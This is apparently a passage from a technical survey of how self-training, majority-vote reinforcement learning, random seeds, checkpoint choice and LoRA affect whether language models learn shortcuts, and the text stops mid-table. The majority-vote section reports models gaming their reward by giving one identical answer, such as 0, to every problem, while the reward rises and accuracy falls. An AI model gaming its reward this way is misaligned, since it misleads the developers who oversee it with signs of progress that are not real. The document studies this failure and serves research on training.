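Higher accuracy can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often chooses a right answer it could already give. Wu and colleagues tried to find out which was true of Mistral-7B. They compared the single most likely answers of the first-round model and a later one, and collected the test problems that only the later model solved. They then let the first-round model try each of these problems up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so they conclude that later rounds mostly made the model better at selecting answers.

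This is fairly good evidence for the mathematics benchmarks, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It means little for CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and random guessing would almost always pick the right one at least once in 64 attempts.

Pass@k can also show that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the chance that each attempt succeeds from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first and from 0.05 to 0 on the second. Pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. A loop that replaced a rare general method with a common shortcut could have this effect, but so could any other loss of diversity.

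Song and colleagues found that, over successive rounds, Qwen-1.5 7B's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k on both GSM8K and MATH. They suggest that the model misclassified rare correct answers as incorrect and so discarded them. Some of the gain in pass@1 came from the first round teaching the 7B and 14B models to write answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards does not always show this trade-off. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight mathematics problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, pass@1 on the AIME 2024 competition had risen by 7.3 percentage points and pass@16 by 16.7. Pass@k also improved for every k up to 16 in most of their other combinations of model and benchmark. These results narrow the claim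 that training only improves selection, but they don't refute it, because a model could still lose ability that shows up only at larger k.

The choice of samples also affects the result. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to list several approaches to a programming problem, then write a solution using each. Before training, they removed the instruction to use a particular approach, so the model saw only the problem and the solution. The table gives average scores on two held-out benchmarks, counting only problems that the original model solved in at most two of 64 attempts.

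| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Ordinary samples hardly helped on these problems, even with 16 times as many attempts. Incorrect solutions that used varied approaches helped much more, so most of the gain came from changing what the model tries. Gurung and colleagues ran only one round of training, so it is unclear whether the variety would last over several. Even varied approaches may not include the intended procedure.

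### When the majority answer becomes the reward

All these loops need a known answer for each problem, except those in which the model judges its own answers. Without a known answer, a developer can sample several solutions and reward those that agree with the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the mistake becomes a training label, as in the earlier calculations on voting. In reinforcement learning, the model can also increase its reward by making its answers agree, even if they are wrong.

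In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without using correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and received a reward of 1 for every solution that matched the majority answer. On two training sets, its peak accuracy on other mathematics tests was about the same as when rewards were based on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its performance improved for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

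After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. This maximizes the reward, because if all 32 solutions give the same answer, each earns a reward of 1, whatever the problem. The average reward jumped just as accuracy on the held-out tests fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved, then got worse after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In one example, its written reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, before it answered 0. In another, its reasoning reached the correct formula, but it again answered 0.

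The model could therefore still solve these two problems, but it had learned a separate rule for the final answer, which its reasoning no longer affected. A test that scores only final answers would make this look like a complete loss of ability, even with pass@k, because every attempt ends in 0.

"Always answer 0" does not count as a reasoning shortcut here because it gets most of the training problems wrong. Checking its answers against the correct ones reveals this immediately, whereas a real shortcut would be harder to notice.

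### Why training strengthens the first majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what a majority-vote reward does to the answers to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If an update reaches its optimum, the new probability p′ satisfies

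p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real updates produce only part of this increase, but He and colleagues proved that if the probability rises at every step and the majority answer never changes, the probability still converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

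Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in 25 separate runs, each on a single mathematics problem, with a related reward for confident solutions. In 22 runs, the model became more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The theorem does not explain the collapse to 0, because it assumes that each problem's majority answer stays fixed. Qwen2.5-3B's majority answers must have changed for 0 to win on so many different problems. An update for one problem also changes the model's answers to others. He and colleagues found that this influence can also improve answers. They trained separate copies of the model on six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and each copy still learned to solve two other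 problems that it had previously got wrong.

### When wrong labels cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) attributes such improvements to the way reinforcement learning combines the gradients from all the problems in a batch into a single update. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own gradient. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem unless many other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

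Let ε be the share of problems with wrong labels. For very large batches, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from correct labels, approaches

ε (s_e / s_g) √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct gradients for individual problems, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each set aligns across problems. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0 and they cancel out, however many there are. A larger batch cannot remove errors that share a direction.

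Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards for the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped some correct rewards at random and others according to response length. The length-based flips removed the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. The last column shows an estimate of how closely the average update matches the one from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

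| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Alignment with correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to each other as errors from a random reward, and the average update matched the correct one in all five models tested. This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number.

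The effect also appeared in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a held-out test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 answers had become correct, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were initially correct became wrong.

Correct rewards still worked better. On the full 500-problem test, the accuracy of the majority answer out of 64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct rewards. The individual updates were similar, but small differences between them accumulated over the run.

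A reasoning shortcut is likely to cause errors that do not cancel. When a model applies the same faulty rule to many problems, we expect the wrong labels to reinforce that rule each time. Wilson and colleagues did not test a model with a known shortcut, so this remains a prediction. Their measurements suggest that such errors were not dominant in the five models they examined, but narrower fine-tuning could make them more common.

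### What separates success from collapse

These results differ partly because the training runs differed in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps of 256 problems, or 5,120 in total. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after training on between 6,400 and 9,600 problems. Wilson and colleagues' favorable result therefore comes from a stage when Shafayat and colleagues' model, which later collapsed, was also still improving. Of the many settings that He and colleagues tried on DAPO with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

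The starting model also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' initial tests of majority-vote rewards, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without collapsing, while the general-purpose Qwen and Llama models failed. A model whose most frequent answer is already right gets better labels, which fits the theorem on how training strengthens the initial majority answer.

Rahman and colleagues then used SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems to try to prepare a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, for majority-vote training. The majority-vote training improved performance on other tests only when the SFT solutions included full reasoning, rather than just the final solutions. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of full reasoning but was not a substitute for it. The models trained on full reasoning also more often wrote steps that supported their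 answers, as judged by another language model.

Easier problems can delay collapse for the same reason. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the third of DAPO problems where its answers were most consistent, which can be selected without knowing the correct answers. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as one trained with correct answers on the full set. But this selection could also favor problems where the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

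Very small training sets can be safe too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer to each problem and then stopped changing, because unanimous answers provide no further training signal. It had no steady supply of new problems to push it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

The evidence on when to label the problems is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. This prevented the collapse, because the model could no longer earn a reward by changing the labels, and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were almost as accurate as those from the current model but produced much less of the correct update. Fixed labels may therefore make training safer but slower, and they preserve any shortcut in the original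 model's answers.

A developer can use a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find a stopping point close to peak accuracy on all the other tests. Held-out problems can reveal a collapse because accuracy falls on almost every problem, but like any in-distribution test, they could miss a shortcut that is getting stronger.

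## Comparing seeds, checkpoints and fine-tuning methods

Comparing runs and checkpoints can show whether another run on the same data would have learned a different rule, or whether the same run had a better rule earlier on. One model's held-out accuracy can't show either. If models that differ only in their seed score alike on held-out problems but differently on harder ones, the training data didn't determine which rule they learned. Checkpoints from one run show when an ability appeared or disappeared. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning tests whether the way training changes the weights affects the rule a model learns.

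### From fine-tuning seeds to pretraining seeds

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all started from the same pretrained weights. On average, two of them agreed on 93.1% of the held-out MNLI problems. They were also fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. In the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The seed therefore changed how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but no model did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

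Older experiments on small networks found even wider gaps. McCoy and colleagues describe one from 2018 by Weber and colleagues, who trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% in distribution, but on the test where they differed most, accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

The BERT experiment varied only the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining also uses a random seed, and a developer who downloads a model gets the weights from just one pretraining run.

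Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much the pretraining seed matters. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, using statements about 5,175 cities. For example, `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728` gives the distance between two cities. The statements identify cities by code number and never give their coordinates, so a model can learn their layout only from the statements.

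Fine-tuning then taught a new task, finding the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10° counted as correct. In the training problems, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The harder test problems mixed the two groups, which changes their structure but adds no steps.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band, and median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.89. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10, and Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation. Sixty-two models passed that threshold, and only 15 reached 0.30. Each score is the highest that a model reached during fine-tuning, so a developer without mixed problems to test on would probably have ended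 up with a lower score.

Pretraining loss was little help in choosing a model. The 27 models with the lowest loss, a tenth of the total, included only two of the best 15. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same pretraining loss, and accuracy on the mixed problems still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy on mixed problems. This is compatible with the BERT results. A few of Yang and Park's pretrained models were borderline, and one of these scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. BERT may have been borderline too. Its fine-tuning seed also set the initial weights of a new classification layer, which gave the seed more influence.

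A low score does not show what rule a model learned. The model may have learned two separate maps, one for the Americas and one for everywhere else. This would be a shortcut, because angles measured on separate maps would be right for every training problem but wrong for most mixed ones. However, measures of the maps' geometry, including how well the two fit together, hardly predicted accuracy, with correlations of at most 0.16. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of underspecification but only suggestive evidence of a particular shortcut.

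### Moving a representation from one model to another

Yang and Park suspected that the difference came from the models' representations of the cities, meaning the activations that encode them. They tested this by giving a poor model a good model's representation.

The transfer has two stages. The poor model first continues its pretraining with an added penalty,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth layer, θ stands for the poor model's weights and θ_teacher for the good model's. The penalty pulls the poor model's activations towards the good model's on the same text. Fine-tuning on the angle task follows, with the penalty still in place. For comparison, Yang and Park trained the poor model to match the good model's outputs instead.

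| Treatment | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Matching the good model's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Matching outputs, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Matching the good model's activations | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Only matching the activations raised accuracy on the mixed problems. Before the transfer, the poor models' most likely next token was the same as the good model's 81% of the time, and output matching raised this to 83% and 84%. Two models can therefore predict the same next token on most of the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

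The transfer only partly succeeded. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty before fine-tuning, one model reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, while the other reached only 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone much of the first stage's effect.

In a separate version of the setup, they fed each city's true coordinates into the model during pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which give each city a consistent but wrong location, left accuracy at 0.17. This is good evidence that a model with the correct geometry can learn the intended procedure from the same fine-tuning data.

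The transfer also worked in Pythia, a family of open language models that includes ten pretraining runs with different seeds at each of several sizes. Yang and Park taught the models facts about invented people, such as the city where each lives and the country that city is in. They asked which country a person lived in when the models had seen that person's two facts only separately. The weakest of the ten models with 160 million weights scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 with a stronger model's activations as the target. It scored 0.256 with its own original activations as the target, so most of the gain came from the stronger model. Experiments on models with 410 million weights gave similar results, but only when the penalty applied to deep layers.

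These models are small by current standards, and seeds may matter less as size increases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the outputs of larger models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never do. But similar outputs are weak evidence that seeds matter less, because Yang and Park's models also had similar outputs.

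### How poorly prepared models still fit the task

Most of the models with a poor representation of the cities still did well on the training problems. Yang and Park traced this to changes that fine-tuning made to the representation. Across the runs, the models whose weights changed most tended to generalise worst (a correlation of −0.40). The differences in weight change were in the embeddings and the first five layers, which build the representation. The last layer changed by a similar amount in models that generalised well and models that generalised badly.

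A correlation of this size leaves much unexplained, so Yang and Park intervened by fine-tuning all the models again with a penalty for changing their fifth-layer activations. They reset the reference activations from time to time so that the models could still change slowly. In-distribution accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Models that generalised well could still learn the task, but many of the others could no longer fit even the training problems.

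This suggests a test that needs no harder problems. Under the penalty, in-distribution accuracy separated the models that generalised from those that did not with an AUC of 0.95. A developer could fine-tune once normally and once with the penalty, and treat much lower held-out accuracy with the penalty as a warning. The angle task does not require a new representation, because the cities' locations are unchanged, but the test could give false alarms on tasks that do. It is also unproven outside this setup.

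An ordinary fine-tuning score depends on both the quality of the pretrained representation and how much of it survives fine-tuning. When Yang and Park used 274 different models as teachers for the same poor model, its improvement had a correlation of 0.70 with the teachers' scores when fine-tuned with the penalty. In a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, the teachers' ordinary scores did not predict the improvement.

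### How much a few runs can show

Few developers can afford 278 runs, and many published comparisons use between one and five. Suppose that n independent runs all fail to generalise. The highest success rate q still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all of which fail | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
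| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |

A training recipe that fails in all five runs could still work almost half the time. Likewise, if none of five runs learns a shortcut, up to 45% of future runs still might.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and this assumption is easy to violate. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related the two groups of cities. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised, and they give an upper bound of 10% on the rate of generalisation. They also tried adding statements about both groups after pretraining, but none of those 25 runs generalised, which gives a bound of 11%. However, the 25 runs came from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned with five seeds, as did 25 of the 30 earlier runs. If the pretraining seed matters most, as it did in their main experiment, it is more cautious to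 count the 25 runs as zero successes in five models, which again gives a bound of 45%.

An average can also hide a split between good and bad runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The same split appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring had not caused it. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a developer who trained only one model per size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

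Zhao and colleagues also found that training runs of a pretrained model can fall into two clusters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some models scored near 0% and others at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The low-scoring models failed to answer in the required format, so this result is about learning a format rather than a reasoning shortcut. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no such split on the same mixture.

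A median can hide bad runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were the same. After training on abstract squiggles, their best type of model had a median accuracy above 95% on three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one of its five seeds did much worse. With one bad run in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad runs is 0.5% to 72%.

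Averages across seeds are more useful for describing a fine-tuning method than for judging the single model a user gets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, though the averages followed a consistent pattern.

Chance can also account for a shortcut that appears in version 1.1 of a model but not in 1.0. If both training recipes produce it in half of all runs, one run of each will give this result a quarter of the time.

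### The choice of pretraining checkpoint

A developer usually can't change the pretraining seed but can sometimes choose among checkpoints from the pretraining run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that this choice can matter even late in the run. They studied OLMo3, whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints.

In one of their tests, the prompt contains solved problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 − 60 =". Continuing the count would give 4, but the correct answer is 8. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

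Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the change. Random jitter from single training steps can't explain the change, because one more step left the answers almost the same. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple and general mechanisms compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data determine which one prevails.

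The starting checkpoint also affected the results of fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same SFT on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. Nearby checkpoints did not match it, which makes a lucky choice less likely, but all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run.

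The tests may not predict behavior on other tasks. A checkpoint that resisted a pattern in one dataset often followed it in another, although results were more consistent for larger models. A developer choosing a starting checkpoint this way should therefore test candidates on problems close to the intended task.

### Accuracy that peaks early in fine-tuning

The best checkpoint can also come in the middle of fine-tuning. One of Yang and Park's models reached at least 0.40 on the mixed problems, then finished at no more than 0.23. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in two much larger models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B, during full fine-tuning.

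The main task is a card game called GeneralPoints. The model gets four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. In training, a jack, queen or king always counts as 10. In the harder test, they count as 11, 12 and 13.

If a king replaces the 10 in this example, the same equation works under the training rule. Under the new rule, that equation gives (7 − 5) × 13 + 4 = 30, and the model has to find a different equation, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

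Jin and colleagues saved 1,100 checkpoints of the Llama model during SFT. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while the training loss and the held-out loss kept falling and accuracy under the original rule kept rising. The Qwen model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. Early stopping, which ends training when held-out loss stops improving, would have missed both peaks.

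A fixed habit of reading face cards as 10 would explain the decline. It is a good example of a shortcut because it never hurts the model's performance in training. The decline alone does not prove that the model learned this habit, since the model could also have become worse at finding unfamiliar equations. Wrong answers that equal 24 when kings count as 10 would be evidence of the shortcut.

Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the earlier peak. It helped the Llama model only when started from a checkpoint between 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues explain that PPO, the method they used, needs a mix of successes and failures to learn from. They also note that many hands have several correct equations. SFT penalises every equation except the one in the training data, while a program that checks the result accepts any correct one.

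These findings complicate Chu and colleagues' influential earlier claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Jin and colleagues reproduced the result behind that claim, but the result compares the model at the end of reinforcement learning with the model at the end of SFT, which has already lost much of its ability. Their best SFT checkpoint did better than the model after reinforcement learning. Finding that checkpoint required test problems with the new rule, which a developer may not have.

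### When longer training helps

Stopping early is sometimes the wrong response. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified chains of thought. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics but little on some other reasoning tests, and had become worse at following instructions. A developer who stopped there could have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

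With eight passes, many of the scores that had fallen rose above the starting model's. The score on GPQA rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3% in the final model, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 37.5% to 55.1%. Several other models showed the same dip and recovery, and results were fairly stable across seeds.

The researchers then tested whether the model needed more updates or more repetition. All three schedules in the table have 640 updates.

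| Training examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

The second and third schedules processed the same number of examples in total, and repeating a small set worked much better than seeing each example once. The first schedule did best, but it processed eight times as many examples.

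Longer training could still lower scores. Sixteen passes with a gradually falling learning rate caused no clear harm, but with a constant rate, some scores on other subjects declined late in training. Doubling that constant rate made most scores fall, including those in mathematics. Answer length was a useful warning sign, since it rose sharply during the early dip in scores, fell during the recovery and rose again when training became too aggressive.

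Training data probably explain part of the difference from Jin and colleagues' results. Their card-game experiments used a setup without long chains of thought. Ren and colleagues also trained on Countdown, a similar arithmetic game, but with long solutions that included checking and backtracking. Training on these solutions raised Qwen3-14B-Base's GPQA score from 44.1% to 53.0%, while training on NuminaMath instead, a set of lower-quality mathematics solutions, reduced it to 38.4%. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and often copied the length of the solutions without the useful methods in them.

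The tests also differ. Jin and colleagues changed a rule that had been constant in training, which can expose a particular shortcut. Ren and colleagues tested transfer to other subjects. Their results are good evidence that SFT can teach broadly useful methods, but they don't rule out shortcuts in the training task, because a model could improve at science while still treating every king as 10. For both tests, scores from many checkpoints are much more informative than a single final score.

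### How LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights

To compare the weights that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum,

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along the direction vᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Both uᵢ and vᵢ are called singular vectors. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest terms. LoRA added strong new terms whose directions were unlike any in the original matrix, which the researchers called "intruder dimensions". They found them in LLaMA2-7B after training on mathematics or code, and in RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, after training on six classification tasks. The intruder dimensions disappeared at very high LoRA ranks.

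Intruder dimensions contributed more to forgetting than to learning the new task. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with rank 256, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33.3%. Reducing a direction of similar strength from the original model made forgetting worse.

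LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on one task, even when both had learned the task equally well, but it forgot more with a high learning rate. It also did worse when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence. After each task, the researchers merged the LoRA weights into the model and started a new LoRA, so the intruder dimensions accumulated.

Some self-training loops could do the same thing by merging a new LoRA after every round. This might cause similar damage, but the six tasks were all different, whereas successive rounds often train on closely related problems. Forgetting is also a separate problem from shortcuts, because a model can retain everything from pretraining and still learn a shortcut for the new task.

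Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning depend heavily on settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its learning rate than full fine-tuning and can fall short when applied to only some layers. In another study it cites, which used 10 to 20 seeds and chose checkpoints on separate data, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to choose a checkpoint and to report its score.

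Fine-tuning methods with similar average effects can still differ on individual tests. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) examined how training on one task or language changes scores on others. In a small comparison, LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost identical average effects, and their individual effects had a correlation of about 0.83. But they agreed on whether a score rose or fell in only about 67% of cases. Some of these disagreements are probably noise around effects close to zero. Still, a LoRA result on a particular test may not hold for full fine-tuning.

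### Whether either method is safer against shortcuts

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reported that full fine-tuning strongly favors simple features, whatever the task, while LoRA favors features that were already common in pretraining.

Shortcuts are simpler than the intended procedure by definition, so this seems to make full fine-tuning the riskier choice. But a shortcut can also be familiar. Consider two cases:

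- **The intended procedure is more familiar.** In the task of deciding whether a + b ≥ 10, the shortcut looks only at a. Addition is very common in pretraining data, so LoRA might favor the intended procedure.
- **The shortcut is more familiar.** In Wen and colleagues' subtraction problems, the shortcut is to continue the count from the earlier answers. Counting is also very common in pretraining data, so LoRA might favor the shortcut.

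These are predictions from the reported biases, and someone would have to test them on the model and task in question.

LoRA may also learn less from unusual examples. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied problems like those in MNLI. On examples that human annotators disagreed about, the loss rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. The rise under LoRA appeared in four BERT-like models and two models that generate text.

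If the few shortcut-breaking problems in a training set behave like these contested examples, LoRA would tend not to fit them and would keep the shortcut. Full fine-tuning would fit them, though perhaps by memorising them as exceptions. Annotator disagreement is a different property from breaking a shortcut, so the comparison justifies testing for this effect but doesn't show that it occurs.

Training length also matters for LoRA. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that generalisation worsens once continued training spreads the weight changes over too many directions. When this happens depends on the task and the model, so researchers still need to compare checkpoints even if they choose a low rank.

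Shortcuts have appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues' video models, trained with LoRA, learned to answer from the text alone, and Bottman and Oblomkov's fully fine-tuned models learned to bluff. Changing the training objective doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two forms of preference tuning, DPO and KTO, on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. The strength of a misleading cue varied from 10% to 90%, and no method was best on every task.

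The evidence therefore doesn't support choosing LoRA or full fine-tuning as a general defense against shortcuts. To find out which is safer for a particular task, a developer has to train with both, tune the learning rate separately for each, and test the resulting models on problems where the suspected shortcut fails. Several seeds are essential because large differences between small groups of runs can occur by chance. For example, suppose one of five LoRA runs and four of five full fine-tuning runs learned the shortcut. If five of the ten runs learned the shortcut and the method made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 21% of the time.

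## Other reasons a fine-tuned model fails on hard problems

Many models do worse on harder problems even when they don't rely on a shortcut. Small errors add up over a long solution, a length limit can cut an answer off, and fine-tuning can damage abilities the model had before. A developer who sees accuracy fall therefore has to check for these causes before blaming a shortcut.

### Transfer between difficulty levels

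Models normally lose some accuracy when the test problems are harder or easier than the training problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from the right and wrong answers. In the version the paper used, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

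Kordi and colleagues used more than 4,000 language models as test-takers for each of six datasets and sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then fully fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B trained on the easiest group of questions did well on the neighboring groups but much worse from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Scores sometimes fell below those of the model before fine-tuning. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions also made the model worse at the easiest ones. A shortcut that works on easy problems and fails on hard ones would not explain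 that result, so at least part of the loss must have another cause.

Some of the decline may be noise, because some datasets had few questions per group. GSM8K had only about 130, so each score has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points, and all the runs used one seed. But MMLU-Pro had about 1,200 per group and shows the same decline, so noise is not the main explanation.

More reasoning steps do not always make a problem harder for a model. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with rated difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

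Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, controlled difficulty by generating the problems. One of their three tasks uses word problems that require a chain of arithmetic steps. Models trained on problems with one to five steps and were then tested on problems with up to 18. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
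|---|---|---|---|---|---|
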